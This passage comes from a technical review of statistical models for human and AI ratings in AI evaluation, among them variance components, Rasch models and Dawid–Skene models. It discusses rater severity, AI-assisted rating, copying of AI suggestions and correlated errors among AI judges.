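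Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied the same trade-off in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used real ratings to simulate two AI models, one that matched human responses and another with 30% of its responses altered at random, and asked how many ratings it would take to tell the models apart. In one of the datasets they drew on, 123 people had all rated the same 350 conversations for safety.

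Treating each rating as if it came from a new person made the results look more certain than they were. With 5,000 ratings and a measure based on majority votes, this gave a p-value of 0.019 (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance). Keeping each person's ratings together raised it to 0.045. For a collection of social media comments, accounting for the same people having rated whole batches increased the number of ratings needed for the majority-vote measure from 500 to 2,500.

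The best balance between the number of raters per output and the number of outputs depended on the data and the measure. For the safety conversations, a measure that compared the full spread of opinion needed 1,000 ratings and worked best with 100 raters on each of ten conversations. The majority-vote measure needed 5,000 ratings and worked best with 40 raters on each of 125 conversations. For the social media comments, majority votes worked best with one rater per comment. Pandita and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider using more than the usual three to five raters per output, at least where opinions differ.

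### Weak points in the estimates

All of these calculations are only as accurate as the estimated variance components, and estimates for a facet with few conditions are very uncertain. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead* reports 200 simulated studies of an AI judge with three versions of its instructions. The estimates were right on average but varied widely between studies.

Suppose researchers measure the severity of ten raters perfectly and calculate its variance. If severity is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to 3.3 times the estimate. With three raters, it runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. With two occasions, the interval for the occasion component would run from a fifth of the estimate to about 1,000 times the estimate. Two sessions therefore provide almost no information about the size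 of the shared occasion effect, which contributed most of the ordinary change in the worked example. This is a strong reason to use a concurrent control, which removes the effect without requiring an estimate of its size.

Analysts estimate variance components by subtraction, so an estimate can also be negative, even though a variance can't. In the worked example, chance might make the output-occasion mean square 0.35 and the residual mean square 0.40, which would give an estimated output-occasion component of −0.005. Analysts usually replace negative estimates with zero, as Song and colleagues did, but a zero obtained this way doesn't show that the source has no effect. If an analyst set the occasion component to zero because of an unlucky sample, the standard deviation of ordinary change would appear to be 0.10 when it was really 0.22.

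This problem casts doubt on Sadab and Sakhawat's estimate of 27 raters. The mean square for differences between systems was 11.85, smaller than the 20.25 for raters' differing tastes in systems, so the usual formula would give a negative variance for systems. If they had set that variance to zero, no number of raters would have been enough. Their projection seems to rely on a higher estimate that still includes the variation from those differing tastes.

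The theory also treats the steps between ratings as equal, but they may not be. A change from 3 to 4 might reflect a smaller difference in opinion than a change from 6 to 7. Scores also have less room to vary near the end of a scale, so if an AI critique persuades raters that nearly every answer deserves a 6 or a 7, the residual may shrink even if their judgments are as unsteady as before.

With yes-or-no labels, the average largely determines the variance. The variance is 0.25 when half of the labels are yes and 0.09 when 90% are. Assistance that made raters say yes more often could therefore reduce several variance components at once without making anyone more consistent. Item-response models deal with this by placing severity on an underlying continuous scale and estimating how each rater turns positions on that scale into scores.

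## Item-response models of severity and scale use

When a rater becomes more lenient, many borderline answers start to pass, but answers that already passed easily have little room to improve. Item-response models, which exam researchers developed to score test-takers, allow for this by measuring leniency in log-odds. The simplest is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For raters who label outputs "acceptable" or "not acceptable", it is:

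log-odds of "acceptable" = output's quality − rater's severity

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the probability of "acceptable" divided by the probability of "not acceptable", and its unit is the logit. When an output's quality, meaning its general standing with raters, equals a rater's severity, the rater accepts it half the time. If the rater's severity then falls by one logit, the rater accepts it 73% of the time. The same drop would raise the acceptance rate of an output that used to pass 90% of the time to only 96%.

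When one rater judges two outputs, the rater's severity cancels out of the difference between the two log-odds. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, notes that the usual model of pairwise choices has the same form, since it depends only on the difference between two rewards. A rater who changes only by becoming more lenient should therefore keep making the same pairwise choices.

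The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989, adds criteria and longer scales:

log(probability of score *k* / probability of score *k* − 1) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold for *k*

Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to score well on a criterion, and each threshold is how hard it is to move up one step on the scale. Suppose an output has a quality of 1.2, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.3, the rater has a severity of 0.4, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5. The log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 is then zero, so the rater is equally likely to give either score. A rater with a severity of −0.6 is 2.7 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3.

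### What thresholds show, and why raters must overlap

Some versions of the model estimate separate thresholds for each rater, which show how that rater uses the scale. For example, two equally severe raters using a five-point scale might have different thresholds, the first at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the second at −3, −1, 1 and 3. The second rater needs a much better output to move from a 4 to a 5. For an output two logits above the middle of the scale, the first rater gives a 5 about 57% of the time and the second only 21%, and their average scores are 4.5 and 4.0. For an output two logits below the middle, the averages are 1.5 and 2.0, so the second rater uses the ends of the scale less often but isn't stricter overall.

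Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds to measure the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale. A large value indicates a rater who does this. One passage of their paper says the opposite, but the equation supports this version.

The model can estimate severity only if raters overlap in the outputs they score. If Ana scores one set of outputs, Ben scores another, and Ben's scores are higher, then either Ben is more lenient or the outputs he scored are better. Shared outputs would make it possible to distinguish the two. The overlap can also be indirect, for instance if Ana and Ben each share some outputs with a third rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish stress that having several ratings per output isn't enough. If five people score one half of the outputs and five others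 score the other half, every output has five ratings, but the two groups don't overlap.

### Fifteen raters of news summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to data from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which OpenAI researchers trained models to write summaries that people preferred. Fifteen raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models, human writers and a method that copied an article's first three sentences.

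The dataset has 6,312 ratings. The paper gives 639 as the number of summaries in one place and the number of articles in another, but it must be the number of articles. Each record holds one rater's four scores for one summary, according to the code and data page for OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), and Baselight's copy of the data, *OpenAI Summarization Corpus*, lists 6,312 records. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found 371 summaries rated by at least two people. If there were only 639 summaries, the other 268 would have one rating each, leaving an average of more than 16 ratings for each of the 371, but there were only 15 raters.

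Agreement between raters was modest. Quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These values were low partly because raters gave so many 7s. On accuracy, pairs of raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time. Most raters were close to average in severity, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also had widely spaced thresholds for many of the sources.

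Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking of the sources. The raw averages below are the overall-quality scores in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

| Source of the summaries | Raw average | Place among AI models after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a model trained on news summaries | 5.92 | Third |
| Human writers | 5.54 | Not a model, but below the top two |
| Larger OpenAI model trained on news summaries | 5.40 | Fourth |
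| Larger OpenAI model trained with human feedback | 5.25 | In the top two |
| Smaller OpenAI model trained with human feedback | 4.86 | In the top two |

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent the models, because severe raters such as rater 10 had pulled down the scores of the larger human-feedback model. But a simpler statistical model with no rater terms had already moved the human-feedback model up one place in the ranking, so severity can't explain the whole change. The paper also reports that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, which would have spread a harsh rater's effect evenly across the summaries. Most articles can't have been rated this way, though, because there were only about ten ratings per article.

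A more serious problem is that they fitted the model separately to each source's summaries, after they failed to estimate a joint model with a term for the source. Each fit had its own zero point, and each rater got a separate severity estimate for each source. The human-feedback summaries were just over half as long as T5's. If a rater disliked short summaries, the fit to the human-feedback summaries would count that dislike as severity, and the adjustment would remove it. The researchers call their analysis a proof of concept. It shows how to find unusual raters but doesn't establish that the raw ranking was wrong.

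### Letting severity and outputs change

To study change, analysts can let a rater's severity differ between occasions or conditions. A gradual change over time is called rater drift. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* checked for drift in raters' criteria by including some comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches of work. Raters preferred one kind to the other at a roughly constant rate. This check would miss a uniform change in severity, which cancels out when raters choose between two summaries. It would also miss opposite changes that left the overall rate the same.

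Differential rater functioning is a difference in a rater's severity between conditions or between groups of outputs. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) tested for it in nine language models that answered ten questions about how hateful social media comments were. In this study, a severe rater gives low hatefulness ratings. They estimated each model's severity with the questions in their normal order and again in reverse. For GPT-OSS 120B, the reverse order raised severity by about 0.61 logits. Where this model had been equally likely to give the higher or lower of two neighbouring scores, it now gave the higher one only 35% of the time. Severity changed significantly in four of the nine models. A study of assistance could use the same design, comparing unassisted and assisted ratings instead of the two question orders.

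The effect of assistance can also vary by output. An analyst can add a term for each output that measures how much its perceived quality shifts in the assisted condition. The model can then describe three patterns of change.

| Change in the assisted condition | Effect on average ratings | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity falls | All outputs rise, and their order stays the same | Recalibration, or deference to an AI that is generous to everything |
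| Thresholds spread out | Good outputs fall and poor ones rise, but their order stays the same | Recalibration of the ends of the scale, or deference to an AI that avoids extreme scores |
| Outputs shift by different amounts | Some outputs may overtake others | New facts, deference to particular verdicts, a redefined criterion or changed values |

Only the last row includes changed values, so it is the most relevant to preference shifts. But a change in values that made every output equally welcome would still look like lower severity.

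The causes in the last row are easier to separate if the AI comments on only half of the outputs, chosen at random. If ratings shift only for those outputs, the raters probably learned facts about them or deferred to the AI's verdicts. If the AI's comments praised candour, and ratings also rise for candid outputs without comments, the raters have probably applied something from the comments more widely. This could be a new reading of the criterion, a change in what they value, or a general fact, since a rater who learns that two medicines are dangerous together will apply this to every output that mentions them.

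### When leniency looks like quality

If assistance lowers every rater's severity by 0.5, raters will accept an output 62% of the time that they previously accepted half the time. The same change would occur if the output were 0.5 better and severity stayed the same. No amount of data on these outputs alone can separate the two explanations, because the equation contains only the difference between quality and severity.

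Fitting separate models to the unassisted and assisted ratings hides the difficulty of telling a change in rater severity from a change in output quality. The Rasch scale has no natural zero, so the analyst has to choose one, and that choice determines which change the models show. If assisted ratings are higher by the equivalent of 0.5 on this scale, setting the raters' average severity to zero in both fits will make the outputs appear 0.5 better, whereas setting the outputs' average quality to zero will make the raters appear 0.5 more lenient, even though the ratings are the same.

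Anchor outputs can solve this by putting both conditions on a common scale. Raters judge these outputs in both conditions, and the AI never comments on them. The analyst fits all the ratings together and holds the anchors' quality fixed across conditions, along with the criterion difficulties and thresholds if these haven't changed. In the table, every output starts at even odds.

| | Anchors accepted | Commented outputs accepted |
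|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 50% | 50% |
| Assisted, severity down by 0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| Assisted, commented outputs up by 0.5 | 50% | 62% |
| Assisted, both changes | 62% | 73% |

The method assumes that raters see the anchors' quality as unchanged. If critiques of other answers make raters value candour, they will rate candid anchors higher too. If the AI praises its chosen answers lavishly, the anchors may look worse by comparison. A varied set of anchors reveals such problems, since all the anchors should move by about the same number of logits if only severity has changed.

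Relying on one anchor question to align two scales is risky, because if the two groups treat that question differently, the difference affects every comparison between the scales. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted one scale only to language models' ratings and another only to people's, then aligned them at a question about sentiment. The models appeared to set a much higher bar than people for calling a comment dehumanizing, violent or genocidal, but that result could reflect a difference in how they treated the sentiment question. The researchers also placed the models on the human scale by fixing the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from people. On that scale, all nine models were more inclined than the median person to rate comments as hateful.

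*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) offers a rough guide to how many anchors a study needs. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. Their severities differed by up to 219 points, although each model's scores correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. In simulated checks, rescoring 20 essays with the old and new versions detected four of the study's five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Calibrating each version against 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, with a typical error of about 7 points.

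These numbers may not apply to people, who can remember an anchor and repeat their earlier score. But the version changes matter for studies of assistance, because if a company updates the assistant halfway through, its suggestions may become much harsher, and raters who defer to it will become harsher too.

### Checking whether the model fits

An analyst should first check that the thresholds are in order, so that each higher score requires more of the quality being measured. When two neighbouring thresholds are reversed, the score between them is never the most likely one, whatever the output's quality. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, the language models' thresholds were badly disordered on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. Krippendorff's alpha for the violence question was still 0.758, so the models agreed fairly well even though the scale didn't work as intended.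 The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring scores.

Apparent changes in scale use can also be an artifact of how the analyst sorts the outputs. In Sunkavalli's study of Portuguese essays, language models scored the fifth with the lowest human scores 62 points above those scores on average, and the fifth with the highest human scores 216 points below. Noise in the human scores would produce some of this pattern by itself, because the lowest-scored essays include many that the human scorers underrated by chance. To check, Sunkavalli took English essays that two people had scored independently, sorted them by one person's scores, and compared the models with the other's. The models compressed the scale on two of the four sets of essays, did not on the third, and stretched it on the fourth.

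The same error can occur in studies of assistance. If an analyst selects the answers that a rater scored lowest without help, the rater's assisted scores for those answers will tend to be higher even if the AI had no effect. Selecting the answers by a different rater's unassisted scores avoids this.

Residuals, the differences between actual ratings and those an item-response model predicts, show where the model fits badly. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared the residuals for eight people and 17 fairly small language models that rated 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The two groups' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but the average sizes of their residuals for each summary and criterion correlated at only 0.09. The language models had relatively more trouble judging whether summaries were consistent with the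 article, while people had more trouble judging coherence.

Cong and colleagues fitted separate models to the two groups, which is less of a problem for a correlation than for a comparison of averages, because a correlation doesn't depend on where zero falls on either scale. A joint fit also gave a low correlation, 0.10. If the result holds for stronger models, an assistant's suggestions may be least dependable on some of the outputs that people judge consistently without help. In a study of assistance, larger residuals in the assisted condition would suggest that raters responded differently to the same suggestions.

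### One scale and several tastes

The Rasch model assumes that, apart from chance, all raters would put the outputs in the same order. If Mia prefers short answers and Tom prefers thorough ones, there is no single quality to estimate. The model gives each answer a score somewhere between their preferences and treats the rest of their disagreement as misfit. An analyst who then drops the raters who fit worst may be dropping everyone who shares a minority preference.

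Researchers in the Rasch tradition reply that misfit is a reason to investigate. Sachdeva and Boudol write that poor fit is information about the questions, the raters or the thing being measured, and that analysts shouldn't adjust the model to remove the misfit. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter adds that misfit may come from faulty questions or from a real second dimension, and warns that analysts can almost always get a good fit by deleting enough questions, even with random data. This reply works only if analysts do investigate, because otherwise a single quality score still hides the disagreement.

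Others prefer to extend the model modestly with terms for each rater's severity on each criterion or group of outputs. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated such terms for nine language models rating comments aimed at 14 identity groups, and 82 of the 126 terms were significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than expected. These terms can describe Mia's dislike of long answers if the analyst thinks to group answers by length.

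In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) infer groups of raters from the data. Ten people labelled 3,000 Italian comments about immigration as racist or not. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.389, and the number of comments each person called racist ranged from 379 to 1,575. The model sorted the raters into a group of six and a group of four, each with its own scale of how racist the comments were, and the two scales had a correlation of 0.60. Both groups contained strict and lenient raters, so the groups differed in which comments they considered racist, not just in how many. The groups disagreed most about comments that mixed political opinion with implied hostility.

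This answers the objection better than a single scale does, but the model puts each rater entirely in one group. Ten raters are also too few to show how common each view is, and Cucco and colleagues' results don't show whether the groups differ in what they value or only in how they understand the word "racist".

With AI assistance, a single scale can make a change of taste look like an improvement. If critiques persuaded Tom to prefer short answers, as most other raters already did, Tom's ratings would fit the scale better, and an analyst might conclude that the AI had made Tom more reliable. A model with two scales could show that Tom had moved from one group to the other, but not why. It would need enough of Tom's ratings in each condition to estimate the group separately.

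All of these models also need labels on a scale. When raters choose between labels with no natural order, such as "false", "misleading" and "off-topic", severity has no clear meaning, and categorical error models are more suitable.

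## Dawid–Skene models of rater error

A rater who sorts flawed answers into such categories might rarely miss a false one but also call many misleading ones false. A model from medical statistics can describe habits of this kind. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wrote about errors in patient records, and showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true condition. Applied to ratings, their model makes three assumptions:

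- Each output has one true label, which the analyst doesn't know.
- Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the rater gives each label when each label is the true one.
- Once the true label is fixed, raters' labels are independent. Knowing that one rater missed a harmful output doesn't help to predict whether another rater missed it too.

Suppose 30% of outputs are harmful, and three raters each detect 80% of harmful outputs and clear 90% of harmless ones. Two of them call an output harmful and one calls it harmless. Because of independence, an analyst can multiply the probabilities:

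- if the output is harmful: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0384
- if the output is harmless: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0063

The probability that it is harmful is 0.0384/(0.0384 + 0.0063), or 0.86.

| "Harmful" votes out of three | Share of outputs | Probability that the output is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.4% | 0.995 |
| 2 | 13.4% | 0.86 |
| 1 | 19.9% | 0.14 |
| 0 | 51.3% | 0.005 |

These raters flag 80% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones, so each "harmful" vote multiplies the odds that an output is harmful by eight. A vote from a rater who flagged 80% of harmful outputs but only 2% of harmless ones would multiply the odds by 40. Unlike a majority vote, the model therefore gives more weight to raters who better distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones.

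### Estimating error rates without the truth

In practice the analyst starts with only the labels. Dawid and Skene's method, expectation-maximization or EM, works by successive approximation:

1. Guess each output's true label, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate how common each true label is and what each rater's confusion matrix would be.
3. Use those figures to calculate the probability of each true label for every output, as in the example.
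4. Recalculate the figures in step 2 with these probabilities as weights, so that an output with a probability of 0.86 counts as 0.86 of a harmful output and 0.14 of a harmless one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures settle.

If 1,000 outputs had exactly the votes in the table, majority voting would label 288 of them harmful, and each rater would seem to detect 84.5% of those. That estimate is too high because each rater's own vote helped decide the majority. The next round of the method, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", lowers the estimate to 82%, and later rounds approach the true 80%.

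The Dawid–Skene model needs at least three raters. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* points out that error rates are impossible to estimate from two fallible observers. With yes-or-no labels, two raters produce four combinations of votes, whose frequencies supply three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns (the share of harmful outputs and two error rates per rater). Three raters supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate the error rates. Checking the independence assumption as well takes a fourth rater.

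Another common problem is that the labels fit a mirror-image solution equally well, in which 70% of outputs are harmful and the raters are nearly always wrong. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) rule this out by requiring every rater to be better than chance, though they note that this is unsuitable if some raters answer perversely.

EM also tends to produce error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) observe in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. If a rater saw only four harmful outputs and caught them all, EM would put the rater's detection rate at 100%, and a single "harmless" vote from that rater would outweigh all the other raters' votes. Pullin and colleagues' software avoids this by starting each rater with the equivalent of eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct. If the true labels were known, four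 catches out of four would give an estimated detection rate of 73%.

### When raters copy the same suggestion

Three independent "harmful" votes give a probability of 0.995. If all three raters instead copied one AI suggestion, and the AI has the same error rates as they do, their votes contain only one judgment, and the probability should be 0.3 × 0.8/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 0.77. An analyst who assumed independence would report 0.995. With ten copied votes, the same analyst would report odds of more than 400 million to one. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that under a persistent shared bias, this kind of updating can produce arbitrarily high confidence in a wrong label.

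The estimated confusion matrices are also wrong. If all three raters always copy the AI, they will all label 31% of outputs "harmful" and the other 69% "harmless". The Dawid–Skene model fits these data perfectly by giving every rater an error rate of zero, although 13% of the labels are wrong.

An independent rater in such a group looks worse than the copiers. Suppose two raters copy the AI and a third, who is equally accurate, works alone. The best-fitting model estimates that the copiers make no errors and that the independent rater's detection rate is 64%, when it is actually 80%, because the model counts every disagreement with the copiers as the independent rater's mistake. In work on medical tests, Torrance (1994) likewise found that when some observers depend on one another, latent class methods (the family that includes Dawid–Skene) underestimate those observers' error rates and overestimate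 those of the independent observers.

Showing each rater a different company's AI would probably only partly help, because AI models share many errors when they act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choices between two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on the same 5.1% of items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set if their errors were independent. Raters who followed these models' suggestions would share many of the same mistakes even if each rater used a different model.

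### Separate matrices for each condition

The simplest change to the model is to give each rater separate confusion matrices for unassisted and assisted judgments. This requires enough labels from each rater in both conditions, and some outputs that raters judge in both, so that the two matrices refer to the same true labels.

Separate matrices don't remove the dependence. Suppose an analyst fits one model to labels from three unassisted raters and three raters who always copy the AI, all judging the same outputs. The unassisted raters' votes contain much more information about the truth, but the copiers' perfect agreement has more influence on the fit. With the error rates above, the model fits far better if it treats the AI's suggestions as the true labels than if it uses the actual true labels. The analyst can avoid this by fitting the unassisted group with only one assisted rater at a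 time, so that no two labels in a fit come from the same suggestion. As with cross-kappa, the assisted rater should be a different person from the unassisted ones.

Even a correct confusion matrix may not show that a rater often copies the AI. Suppose a rater working alone would detect 80% of harmful outputs and clear 90% of harmless ones. The AI has the same error rates, and the rater copies it on a random 40% of outputs. The table gives the chance that the rater says "harmful".

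| True label | AI suggests "harmful" | AI suggests "harmless" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 88% | 48% | 80% |
| Harmless | 46% | 6% | 10% |

The overall figures are the same with and without the AI, so an analyst who compared the two conditions' matrices would find no effect. The copying shows up only when the analyst separates the ratings by what the AI suggested.

### Adding a term for the suggestion

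In a suggestion-dependent model, the probability of a label depends on both the true label and the suggestion. In each row of the table, the suggestion changes that probability by 40 percentage points, which is the rate of copying. To estimate this rate, researchers need a record of every suggestion and enough outputs on which the AI was wrong. If the AI were right 98% of the time, 500 outputs would include only about ten wrong suggestions.

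They also need unassisted ratings of the same outputs. The AI may call a harmful output harmless because the harm is well hidden, and raters would often miss that harm even without the suggestion, so a gap between the columns would appear in both conditions. Only the additional gap in the assisted condition is due to the suggestion, and it could come from persuasion as well as copying.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use a related idea to detect crowdworkers who secretly paste in an AI's answers. They group the questions by the AI's answer. Within each group, they compare how often two workers agree on the same question with how often their answers match across different questions. Workers who only copy match equally often in both comparisons, so their score, the difference between the two rates, is about zero. Workers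 who contribute their own judgments agree more often on the same question.

The method doesn't require true labels, only AI labels for some of the questions, and researchers who run an assistance study already have these in the suggestions they displayed. In tests with two subjective labelling datasets and five language models, the human labels generally had enough in common beyond the AI's answers for the method to detect simple copying. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may take a substantial number of verified answers to catch people who look at the AI's answer and decide case by case whether to use it. Many honest users of an AI assistant work this way. The score measures how much independent information a rater provides, so it can't replace a confusion matrix.

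### Modelling dependence and difficulty

Other models describe the dependence between raters directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adds a term for each pair of judges that makes them more or less likely to vote alike. In the paper's three-judge example, an analyst who knows each judge's error rates exactly but assumes independence becomes almost certain of the wrong label. The paper's method did better than the classical ones on three real tasks with AI models as the judges.

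Such models need far more data. Ten raters form 45 pairs, so if the dependence differs between harmful and harmless outputs, the model must estimate 90 quantities in addition to the original model's 21. More labels of the same kind may not be enough, because raters who copy each other can still appear accurate. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to find out which errors judges share.

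Yang and colleagues similarly point out that repeating a review is useless if the reviewer is as likely to approve a wrong label that a shared bias supports as to approve a correct one. A fresh label can help under some conditions, and with AI assistance the obvious way to get one is to ask someone who hasn't seen the AI's suggestion. The gains from modelling this can be modest, though. Where shared bias made reviews unreliable, their method reduced the expected loss from errors and checks by 4.65% on average, compared with a method that tracked correctness and bias separately.

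Raters can also make the same mistakes without influencing one another, because some outputs are hard for everyone. An analyst might otherwise mistake this shared difficulty for copying, so Han and colleagues subtract each output's difficulty from the rater's ability, using the log-odds scale that item-response models use for severity. A rater who is right 90% of the time on an average output would be right 77% of the time on an output one logit harder on that scale.

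They tested this on roughly 4,000 dental X-rays that the same five dentists had checked for early decay. The plain Dawid–Skene model failed a basic check, because data simulated from it contained too many X-rays on which the dentists disagreed. Only three of the 18 models they compared passed their checks on how many positive votes each dentist gave and each X-ray received, and all three included difficulty. The result was less clear for about 3,000 pairs of sentences that nearly 200 crowdworkers had labelled. None of the models reproduced the votes per pair well, and the plain Dawid–Skene model predicted individual labels slightly better than the versions with difficulty.

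Modeling difficulty adds at least one unknown for every output, so each output needs several raters. A simpler alternative called GLAD gives each rater one ability and each output one difficulty. But as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes, GLAD assumes that errors are symmetric, so it can't represent a rater who misses many harmful outputs but rarely flags a harmless one.

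### Matrices that change over time

A rater may start out sceptical of an AI and gradually come to rely on it. Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, let each person's confusion matrix drift a little with every judgment. They developed the method for volunteers who looked for exploding stars in telescope images and might improve with practice. The method requires knowing the order of each rater's judgments and having enough of them to tell drift from chance. If assistance begins on a known date, it is simpler to fit separate matrices before and after that date, but a drifting matrix could show whether reliance kept growing afterwards. Separating reliance from practice would still require a control group without the AI.

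Simpson and colleagues' original model didn't allow a rater to judge the same item twice, because the two judgments are likely to be highly correlated. Their drifting version allows repeats that are far enough apart, on the grounds that the rater may have changed in the meantime. This is a strong assumption in a study of assistance, since a rater's lasting reaction to an output could keep even judgments made weeks apart correlated.

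### Does every output have one true label?

All of these extensions still assume that each output has one true label. This is reasonable for factual errors, because an answer either gives the right dose of a medicine or it doesn't, even if raters disagree. It is much less reasonable for preferences.

Suppose ten raters choose between a short and a thorough answer to each of 100 questions, with the order shuffled. Seven always choose the short answer and three always choose the thorough one. Starting from majority votes, the Dawid–Skene model labels the short answer as truly better every time and estimates that seven raters are always right and three are always wrong. It then treats each minority vote for a thorough answer as evidence for the short one, because a rater who is always wrong reveals the right answer by rejecting it. Requiring raters to beat chance, as Han and colleagues do, would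 prevent this reversal but leave the minority's votes with almost no weight.

A change of taste can look like an improvement, as it can on a single quality scale. If an AI's critiques persuaded the three raters to prefer short answers, their estimated accuracy would rise from 0% to 100%.

One reply is to look for groups of raters, as Simpson and colleagues did when they grouped their volunteers partly by the similarity of their confusion matrices. This can reveal that three raters share a pattern, but it still treats the pattern as error about a common truth. *Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing* (2014) mentions a separate line of research on subjective tasks, which allows several reasonable answers instead of a single correct one. The model of racist comments that gave each of two groups its own scale is closer to that approach. It needs enough labels from every group, so a taste that only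 one or two raters have will probably still look like error.

Another reply is to keep the full distribution of labels. If 70 of 100 raters find a joke offensive, the analyst reports 70% and makes no claim about the truth. A Dawid–Skene model instead estimates the probability that the joke "is" offensive, and if every rater were right 80% of the time, a 70 to 30 split would make that virtually certain. The full distribution preserves both minority views and careless answers, but it can't separate them on its own.

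### STABLEVAL and posterior credit

In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) fit a Dawid–Skene model, but they give each output partial credit in proportion to the label probabilities instead of choosing the most probable label. If a harmless answer earns one point and a harmful one earns none, an answer with two "harmful" votes in the earlier example gets 0.14 points. Each AI system's score is its average credit. They aim for a ranking of systems that changes little when the set of raters changes.

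To test this, they repeatedly dropped some of the raters and measured how much each system's rank varied. The table gives the standard deviation of each system's rank, averaged over systems, so lower numbers mean a more stable ranking.

| Data | Systems | Raters | Majority vote | Most probable Dawid–Skene label | Posterior credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, preferences between chatbots' answers | 6 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
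| ConvAbuse, abuse in conversations with chatbots | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS, factual support for summaries | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR, summaries of medical evidence | 6 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

Posterior credit helped on MT-Bench, where raters disagreed most, but with all the raters included it ranked the six systems in the same order as majority voting. The perfect scores in the middle rows mean little because each ranking had only two systems. Posterior credit did slightly worse on the medical summaries. That dataset has only 39 outputs and two raters, too few raters to estimate confusion matrices from the labels, so the results there must depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

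Bonagiri and colleagues also ran simulations with known true scores. They write that posterior credit consistently had lower error than majority voting, but their results include exceptions. With three labels per output, a common number in practice, the mean squared error was 0.0057 for credit, 0.0048 for majority voting and 0.0036 for the most probable Dawid–Skene label. Credit had a clear advantage over majority voting when many raters gave deliberately wrong answers. When 40% of raters did so, the error was 0.0055 for credit and 0.0084 for majority voting.

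Posterior credit only partly solves the problem for preferences. It expresses uncertainty about one true label, so the minority's influence still disappears with enough raters. To use MT-Bench, Bonagiri and colleagues had to convert wins, ties and losses into "correct", "partial" and "incorrect". They warn that such models could obscure genuine minority perspectives, and that raters' labels may not be independent. If raters copied a shared suggestion, credit would move towards 0 or 1, as the ordinary probabilities do, and the ranking could become more stable because the raters were repeating the same mistakes.

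### What a changed confusion matrix leaves open

Suppose the analyst has accounted for copying between raters and is confident about the true labels. A rater who used to detect 80% of harmful outputs and clear 90% of harmless ones now has a different confusion matrix with the AI's help.

| Assisted rates | What changed | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 90%, clears 80% | The rater flags more outputs but distinguishes them no better | Greater concern about missed harms, a broader reading of "harmful", deference to an alarmist AI |
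| Detects 90%, clears 95% | The rater distinguishes them better | New facts, closer attention, deference to an accurate AI |
| Detects 70%, clears 80% | The rater's labels match the true ones less often | Misleading suggestions, or a new view of what counts as harm |

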